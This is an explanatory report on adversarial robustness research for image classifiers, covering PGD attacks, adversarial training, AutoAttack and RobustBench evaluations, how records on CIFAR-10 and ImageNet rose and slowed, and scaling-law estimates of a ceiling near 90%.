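# The slowdown in adversarial robustness research and where its researchers went

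## What is adversarial robustness, and how is progress measured?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. They measure progress by the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. That share rose more slowly after about 2019, and by 2024 prominent researchers were calling the field stuck. Meanwhile, mechanistic interpretability research was attracting newcomers, which raises the question of whether slow progress in robustness led people to work on other problems.

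According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues on networks with provable robustness, two groups found the weakness independently. Biggio and colleagues, approaching it from computer security, showed that malicious changes to an input could get past both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can do well on ordinary noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

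### The cat and the guacamole

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed a standard example of an adversarial attack in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading classifier labels a photograph of a tabby cat "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. It labels an altered copy, which people can hardly tell from the original, "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives code for an attack of this kind on Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The network takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The attack can change each number by at most two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

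The method closely resembles ordinary training. Training changes the network's weights and leaves the images alone, whereas the attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone. It starts from the original photograph and runs as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the log-probability of "guacamole" with respect to every colour value. The gradient gives, for each value, how fast that log-probability would rise or fall if the value went up a little.
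2. Move all the values a small distance in the direction that makes "guacamole" more likely.
3. Project the result back into the permitted range. Any value that has strayed more than 2/255 from the original returns to the edge of that range, and any value that no longer describes a valid colour returns to the nearest valid one.
4. Repeat.

Athalye's code does this 100 times and prints the loss, the negative logarithm of the guacamole probability, every ten rounds. At round 10 the loss is 4.19, a probability of about 1.5%. The probability rises to about 56% at round 20, 97% at round 30 and 99% at round 100. Rotating the finished picture by 22.5 degrees undoes the effect. Athalye then makes a second version by averaging the loss over ten random rotations in every round, with a larger limit of 8/255, and the network classifies that picture as guacamole even after it is rotated.

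This procedure is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. Most attacks on image classifiers are variations on it.

### Threat models and budgets

A robustness score means little without a threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows and may change. The usual one, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, adopt for their public leaderboard of defended classifiers, gives the attacker complete knowledge of the network. The attacker may add any change δ to the image as long as the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Researchers measure that size with a norm, and two norms dominate the field:

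- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, max |δᵢ|. Every value may move by up to ε at once.
- ℓ2 is the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). A large change in one place uses up budget that the attacker could have spent elsewhere.

The most common test dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. The standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each value may change by up to about 3% of its range. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to shift one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and shift every value by about 0.009, a little over 2/255. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Scores measured at different budgets are not comparable.

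Researchers chose these limits so that no permitted change should alter the true label. Much larger budgets make the test meaningless, because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Small budgets, however, leave out rotations, colour shifts and other changes that would not fool a person either. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

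### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its own training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of permitted changes. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images drawn from the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that makes the loss on an image largest. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

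Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Their update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. It differs from the guacamole attack in two ways. It pushes the picture away from the correct label, towards no wrong label in particular, and it uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, all on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original and the attack begins, as theirs did, from a random point inside the budget, say 125. If the gradient is positive the value goes to 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128, and there it stays unless the gradient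 changes sign.

Training then proceeds as usual, with the attack's altered images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives some justification for this shortcut. It shows that for a smooth function, the gradient at the worst point also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks of this kind are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst point only roughly. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

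The defended CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy), compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The same defended network's accuracy fell as the attacker used more steps, from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

### Why a tested score is too high and a proved score too low

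True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and is impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

Suppose a network is tested on ten images, with a fixed limit on how much each can be changed. Attacks make it misclassify four, including any it already gets wrong unaltered. The other six survive every attack tried, so the empirical robust accuracy is 60%. For three of those six, there is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can make the network wrong, so the certified robust accuracy is 30%. The last three are undecided because no attack has broken them and no proof covers them, so the true robust accuracy could be 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. A stronger attack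 might break one of these three and lower the upper bound of 60%, and a better method of proof might cover one and raise the lower bound of 30%.

An image that verification leaves undecided may still be safe from attack. Brau and colleagues stress that a network can be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, and adversarial training on its own tends to produce such networks. They also point out that a proof of robustness shows only that the network's answer is stable. A network can provably give the same wrong label to an image and every image near it, so certified robust accuracy counts an image only if the network also labels it correctly.

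The two bounds sometimes almost meet. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network, built for provable robustness, with a proved score of 32.24% and a tested score of 32.64%, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. But building it this way greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### AutoAttack

Many defences looked robust only because they were tested with weak attacks, and later attacks broke them. This happened partly because each team chose the settings for testing its own defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust.

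Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget so that they can search widely. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then return to the best point found so far. One version uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack without a direction to follow. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct class and a wrong one by another gap between raw scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result.

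The difference can be large. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, which would have made the network look almost invulnerable. The version with the ratio lowered it to 41.16%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 for each image, and so it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein's results for the network of Mądry and colleagues show the effect:

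| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues (ℓ∞, 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy | 44.75% |
| PGD with automatic steps, difference of logits ratio | 44.28% |
| FAB | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four, worst case for each image) | 44.04% |

The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks succeed on somewhat different images. It is three points below the 47.04% previously reported for the network, a modest correction that suggests the conjecture about PGD was not far wrong for this network. Still, comparing the score in an old paper with an AutoAttack score in a new one understates the improvement, because the older network faced an easier test. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised networks and got a lower score than the original paper in all but one case. They presented it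 as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the case of MeanSparse

By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues complained that it was often unclear which defences worked. They built RobustBench to compare networks under the same attack and the same limit on how much an input can be changed. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the figures reported by a defence's inventors. A new entry needs a public paper, and the organisers mark its result as unverified unless the inventors share the trained weights.

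RobustBench also excludes three kinds of network. The first has gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for instance because it rounds its input to a few levels. The second behaves randomly, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. The third solves an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, so calculating its gradients takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs, unless they come with proofs, mostly hinder standard attacks without making the network much more robust. They concede that the restriction may occasionally keep out a good idea, but without it the leaderboard would need a custom-built attack for every such entry.

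AutoAttack can still give too high a score to a network that satisfies the rules. It prints a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, a sign that the gradients may be misleading. To correct an inflated score, researchers design an adaptive attack against the particular defence. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score but ranks networks by their lowest score from any evaluation, listed as "best known robust accuracy".

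MeanSparse, for example, is an addition to an adversarially trained network. It flattens small variations in the network's internal signals around their average, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations more than correct classification does. In April 2026, RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same network without it scored 73.71%, so MeanSparse appeared to add about a point and a half. But an adaptive attack reduced the MeanSparse version's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. An adaptive attack also reduced a second MeanSparse entry from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the underlying network.

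The flattening is a likely explanation. Where the added step turns a range of signals into one value, a small change to the picture doesn't change the step's output, so the gradient is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had described this general problem years before. The attack that lowered the MeanSparse scores combined the same automatic version of PGD that AutoAttack uses with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the defended network unchanged but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the added step.

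For most entries, the two columns agree to within about a tenth of a point. This is only partly reassuring, because for many of them the leaderboard records no evaluation beyond AutoAttack. The higher MeanSparse entry was corrected by 2.18 points, more than the gap between any two adjacent entries in the top ten.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A robustness researcher asks whether any permitted change to the cat photograph alters the label, while an interpretability researcher asks which parts of the network respond to fur or ears and how later layers combine those responses into the label "tabby cat". Researchers can test such an explanation by switching off those parts and checking whether the label changes as expected.

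## How much did robust accuracy rise after 2019?

The best tested score on CIFAR-10 rose by 15 percentage points between 2017 and 2019, and by another 14 between 2019 and 2024. The second rise took more than twice as long and depended on adding images to the training set. For networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, the best score has hardly changed since 2021. On ImageNet, by contrast, the largest gain came between September 2022 and February 2023.

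### The CIFAR-10 records

The copy of RobustBench stored on 2 April 2026 lets readers trace the CIFAR-10 record back to 2017, because the organisers ran AutoAttack on old networks as well as new ones. AutoAttack dates from 2020, so nobody in 2018 knew exactly what the record was.

The starting point is the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. In January 2019 Zhang and colleagues posted TRADES, a version of adversarial training whose loss uses both the original and the attacked copy of each image, and reached 53.08%. Four months later Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% with a slightly smaller network by adding unlabelled images to the training set. Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) also trained on extra images, but used much larger networks.

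The records since then have relied on training images made by a generative model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million of them. Peng and colleagues (2023) used the same number with a modified network design, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used 300 million.

| First posted | Work | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
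|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | extra, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | extra | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | extra | 92.23% | 66.56% |
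| February 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 70-16, modified | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All eight models are WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers. In a name such as 34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is how many times wider they are than in a basic design. The table leaves out a few short-lived records, such as 54.92% in early 2019 and 60.04% in April 2020. The TRADES score is for a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, so it is very slightly higher than it would be at 8/255.

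The top score on the leaderboard stayed at 66.56% for almost two years after March 2021. A copy of the rankings that Croce and colleagues published in early 2022 still has that score at the top. The record later rose by about seven points, although in early 2022 it was reasonable to conclude that it had stopped rising.

### How fast the record rose

Percentage points are not always a fair unit. The images that a network still gets wrong are presumably the harder ones, so a point gained at 70% may take more than a point gained at 45%. Log-odds are one way to allow for this. The odds are the share of images classified correctly under attack divided by the share that are not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

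log-odds = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

The 2017 record has a p of 0.4404, which gives odds of 0.79 and log-odds of −0.24. The odds rose to 1.47 (log-odds 0.39) in May 2019 and 2.80 (log-odds 1.03) in 2024. They nearly doubled in about two years, then took about five more to nearly double again.

| Period | Change in the record | Points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 44.04% to 59.53% | 7.7 | 0.31 |
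| 2019 to 2021 | 59.53% to 66.56% | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| 2021 to 2024 | 66.56% to 73.71% | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| 2024 to April 2026 | none | 0 | 0 |

These rates are based on whole calendar years, which is precise enough for the comparison. From 2019 to 2024, the record rose by 2.8 points, or 0.13 log-odds, a year. The pace fell by a factor of 2.7 in points and 2.4 in log-odds, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the slowdown.

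The choice of 2019 as the turning point is less certain. The early rate is based on little data because the leaderboard has only one network from before 2019, and two papers posted within five months of each other account for the whole early rise. The record also kept rising fairly quickly for a while afterwards, gaining more than six points in the 17 months to October 2020. Dividing the period in October 2020 instead gives an even sharper contrast, with a rise of almost 22 points in the roughly three years before and fewer than eight in the years up to 2024. The slowdown is clear whichever dividing date is used, but it was gradual.

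Progress also slowed on two related tests in the tables of Croce and colleagues. For ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best score rose from 69.24% in September 2019 to 80.53% in October 2020 and 84.97% in February 2023. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it rose from 28.42% in January 2019 to 36.88% in October 2020, or about 4.8 points a year, and then by about 2.5 points a year to 42.66% in February 2023.

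### With the original training images only

RobustBench's column for extra data can mislead, because the organisers count a network trained on generated images as having no extra data. This makes some sense if the generative model learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, since no new photographs come in. But a network trained on 300 million additional pictures has far more training data than TRADES used, and only the notes beside each entry show the difference.

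The best score rose much more slowly among networks trained without either kind of added image. It went from 53.08% in January 2019 to 56.17% in April 2020 (Wu and colleagues) and 57.14% in October 2020 (Gowal and colleagues' network trained without extra images). Addepalli and colleagues reached 58.04% in 2021. The highest such entry in April 2026 was a 2024 network by Chen and colleagues at 58.09%, a gain of five correctly classified images out of 10,000.

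Six papers posted after October 2020 each have a best entry of this kind between 57.09% and 58.09%, despite using quite different methods, including new loss functions, new ways to vary the training images, and attacks whose strength the network learns during training. Given how close these results are, it seems unlikely that another small change to adversarial training would have scored above that range.

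Many researchers deliberately compare methods without added data, which affected how the field looked to them. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes leaving out additional data as a conventional fairness assumption in adversarial training. The convention is reasonable, because if one team trains on more images than another, nobody can tell whose method is better. But it also keeps researchers working on the part of the problem where scores have changed least.

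### What the added images and larger networks contributed

Gowal and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of training with and without extra images. The same 70-16 design reached 65.87% robust accuracy with the extra images and 57.14% without them. That 8.7-point difference is larger than the increase in the overall record between October 2020 and 2024.

Network size mattered too, at least once there were more images to learn from. Rebuffi and colleagues trained several networks with one million generated images each:

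| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (a small, older design) | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% |

The last step added 36 layers but raised robust accuracy by less than half a point. Without added images, Gowal and colleagues got 56.82% from a 34-20 network and 57.14% from the 70-16 one. A bigger network seems to have helped little there, although those two are closer in size than most of the pairs in the table.

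The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. In 2021, a 28-10 network trained with 100 million generated images reached 63.38% robust accuracy. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models* reached 67.31% with the same design and 20 million images from a newer kind of generator. Its training may have differed in other ways, so the images may not account for the whole four-point gain.

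Changes to the method alone raised robust accuracy much less. Peng and colleagues' new design scored 0.38 percentage points higher than the standard 70-16 network when trained with the same number of generated images. A new loss function by Cui and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a 28-10 network trained with 20 million generated images from 67.31% to 67.73%.

The best score rose by 20.6 points between TRADES and the 2024 record. Among networks trained only on the original images, it rose by five over the same years, so roughly three quarters of the rise appeared only in networks trained with added images, most of which were also larger. This split comes from comparing records, not from an experiment. Nobody on the leaderboard has trained a 94-16 network on the original 50,000 images alone, and the newer methods may work better with plentiful data than without it. The 2024 record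 came from a study of how robustness grows with network size and data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises that growth as levelling off near 90%.

### ImageNet did not slow at the same time

Progress on ImageNet did not also slow, which suggests that robustness research had not simply run out of ideas in 2019 or 2020. Croce and colleagues list the records for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The first comes from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues, and the next from a study by Salman and colleagues of how well robust networks adapt to new tasks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) then set a record with a transformer, a type of network first developed for language. Liu and colleagues (2023) and Xu and colleagues (2023) used Swin-L, a larger transformer.

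| First posted | Work | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| July 2020 | Salman and colleagues | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| September 2022 | *A Light Recipe* | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| February 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| December 2023 | Xu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

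From July 2020 to February 2023, the ImageNet record rose by 21.4 points, or 8.3 points a year. In log-odds, it rose by 0.34 a year, slightly faster than the CIFAR-10 record in its best period. The CIFAR-10 record rose by about half as many points over the same months, from 60.04% to 70.69%.

Part of the explanation is that ImageNet had more room for ordinary improvements. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained a medium-sized transformer, Swin-B, for only ten passes through the training set, to save time. The model scored 38.61% under AutoAttack. This was published in October 2022 as the best ImageNet result, although *A Light Recipe* had reported 47.60% the month before. Four months later, Liu and colleagues reached 56.16% with the same architecture, so most of the roughly 18-point gain must have come from training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned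 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu's group trained the larger Swin-L for 300 passes, with stronger variation of the training images.

ImageNet's training set is also more than twenty times the size of CIFAR-10's, which may be why the ImageNet record rose so much without generated images. The leaderboard lists 29 of its 30 robust ImageNet networks as using no additional training data. But some of those networks may have started from weights trained on other images, so this is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 comparison.

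The ImageNet record barely rose after February 2023. The December 2023 record is 0.12 points higher, or six of the 5,000 test images. A version of Swin-L with MeanSparse once appeared to reach 62.12%, but its best known robust accuracy is 58.92%, below that of the network it started from. RobustBench includes only networks that someone has added, so its highest score, 59.68%, may not be the highest anyone has achieved.

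### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers seldom report how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary network from that of each robust one.

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks on unaltered images depends a good deal on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, 13.06 points below the best ordinary classifier but only 4.56 below the median one. Robustness alone does not explain the 13-point gap, because the best ordinary classifiers also differ from the robust ones in design and sometimes in the amount of training data.

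To isolate the clean accuracy lost to robust training, Bunzel also compared robust and standard networks of the same architecture. Across all the robust networks, old and new, the average loss was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 networks had an exact counterpart. On CIFAR-10 only 41 of 96 did, and he used a close relative for the others, though the exact matches alone give a similar loss of 7.92 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* found a similar loss by training three sizes of XCiT on ImageNet with both standard and robust training. The robust versions lost between 7.7 and 8.9 points.

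The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average robust ImageNet network was 25 points behind the best ordinary classifier of the time in 2019 and about 14 points behind in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the record holder's clean accuracy rose from 87.14% in 2017 to 93.68% in 2024. The 2017 network still correctly classifies about half of the images it gets right unaltered when AutoAttack perturbs them, and the 2024 network correctly classifies 79%.

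Some recent work has aimed to improve clean accuracy rather than set a new robustness record. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher than that of the largest network in *Better Diffusion Models*, and its robust accuracy is one point lower. This is probably a good tradeoff for many practical uses, but MixedNUTS ranks sixth on the leaderboard, one place below the other network.

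### Has progress stopped since 2024?

The April 2026 leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 score above the 2024 record of 73.71%, and Bunzel, collecting data in July 2026, found that its newest network dated from 2024. This could mean that researchers can't beat the record, that few are trying, or that they no longer submit their networks. The code repository that Croce and colleagues maintain had gone eleven months without a change when a software index copied it, so infrequent updates may partly explain the lack of new records. The gap since the 2024 record was also about as long in April 2026 as the one that ended in February 2023.

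Papers from 2026 offer some further, indirect evidence. Reznik and colleagues still treat the 2023 Swin-L as state of the art on ImageNet, though they picked 17 other networks for comparison from a February 2025 copy of the rankings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller-scale experiment, using ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Adding a component that rescales the network's internal signals raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%, a larger gain than from any of the seven earlier add-ons tested.

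But a ResNet-18 trained without added images has held a score of 52.48% on RobustBench since 2022, thanks to a better training recipe. The paper's gain against a 100-step PGD attack was 9.5 points, three times its gain under AutoAttack, which suggests that much of the improvement disappears against stronger attacks. The paper improves on its own baseline but doesn't raise the best scores, though its new component may still prove useful when added to a stronger recipe.

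"Plateau" is a fair description of progress on CIFAR-10 if it means slower gains from about 2019, and a better one if it means almost no gains from 2021 with the original training images. Robust accuracy still rose into 2024, and there is too little evidence since then to tell whether the limit lies in the problem or in the effort going into it. Researchers with the computing power to train a very large network on tens of millions of generated images could still set records in 2023 and 2024, while those comparing new training methods on the standard 50,000 images had seen the best score rise by about one point since late 2020.

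## What would further gains cost, and is there a ceiling?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could probably rise by another two or three points with ten times the computing behind the 2024 record. Getting close to 90% would take hundreds of millions of times as much. These estimates come from scaling laws, which are fitted to the results of many training runs and predict a network's performance from the resources used to train it. The main study of this kind also predicts a ceiling near 90%, which it attributes to the fact that an attack within the usual budget can change a picture of a horse so much that people see a dog.

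### A first scaling law

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They used four sizes of WideResNet, with 36 to 266 million weights, and varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps (one to ten) and the length of training. Some of the networks also trained on one million generated images. The authors divided the range of computing budgets into 19 parts, took the best AutoAttack score in each and fitted a power law:

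accuracy = C × (training operations)^α

The fitted exponent α, which relates accuracy to the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), was only 0.01. Ten times as many operations would therefore multiply accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, raising a network at 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to the number of operations.

This formula has no ceiling, but it soon proved too pessimistic. The 2024 record run used roughly 30 times as many operations as Debenedetti and colleagues' largest run. The formula would predict about 62% robust accuracy for the record run, but it reached 73.71%. Data is probably the main reason, since the record network trained on 300 million generated images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that extra computing helped more when they added generated images. Their networks also had low robust accuracy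 to begin with. One used the same settings as a published network that reached 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%, and they could not find the cause.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which set the 2024 record, varied both the number and the quality of the generated images. The researchers trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is 0 when the two match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so a larger training set meant new images.

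Their main formula predicts the loss L on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it is the source of the predicted ceiling. For perfect generated images, the fit gave

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

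Poorer images raise E. At an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, E is 0.56 and B falls to 7.53. A second fit, a straight line, converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The record network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The formula's three terms come to 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. That is very close to the measured 73.71%, although the network was larger than any used in the fit. The two accuracies are not quite comparable, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, and because the record run also mixed in real CIFAR-10 images.

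With perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula gives a loss of 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90%. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues actually had, the formula predicts that accuracy levels off at about 84%.

### What the computing would cost

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because every training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this computing in forward passes, where one forward pass is one calculation of the network's answer. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per image. Their method takes about 27, of which 20 go on the ten attack steps. Over the whole record run, this comes to about 7,822 operations per weight per image. With 366 million weights and 500 million images, the run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

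Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial gives the same two figures as the original paper, more than 10²¹ operations for the record and about 10³⁰ to approach the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the larger figure as about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 accelerator chips, which implies that each chip sustains 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the record run would take 39 days on one chip, or a little over two minutes on all 25,000.

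The table applies their formula to a range of budgets, assuming the best split between network size and number of images.

| Training operations | Time on 25,000 chips | Accuracy with the best images used | Accuracy with perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.6 minutes | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 16 minutes | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 26 hours | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10²⁷ | 3 years | 81.6% | 87.4% |
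| 10³⁰ | 3,000 years | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| unlimited | – | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in computing closes about 24% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the gains shrink. With the best images used, the first tenfold increase adds 2.4 points and the ninth adds less than 0.3. At 10³⁰ operations, the formula gives a network of about three trillion weights, trained on 45 trillion perfect images. Such images may never exist, since a generator trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs has only those to learn from. Brau and colleagues also doubt that generated data can keep adding robustness indefinitely.

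A theoretical result suggests why robustness needs so much data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a classification problem in which each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1, followed by one tiny value whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the tiny value. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the ±1 values, which determine it by an arbitrary rule. With 20 of these ±1 values there are about a million combinations, and with 30 there are about a billion. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no method can learn it from a training set that covers only a small fraction of the combinations.

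CIFAR-10 is less extreme than the example, but it also contains faint signals that ordinary classifiers can learn from. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what was left still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small attack would wipe out signals this faint, so a robust classifier has to do without them.

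### Why some attacked images no longer show their original label

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether people could do better than the predicted ceiling. They took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions in their own time and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

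The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the attacked images, or 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered ones. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, the authors assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, which gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images counted as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

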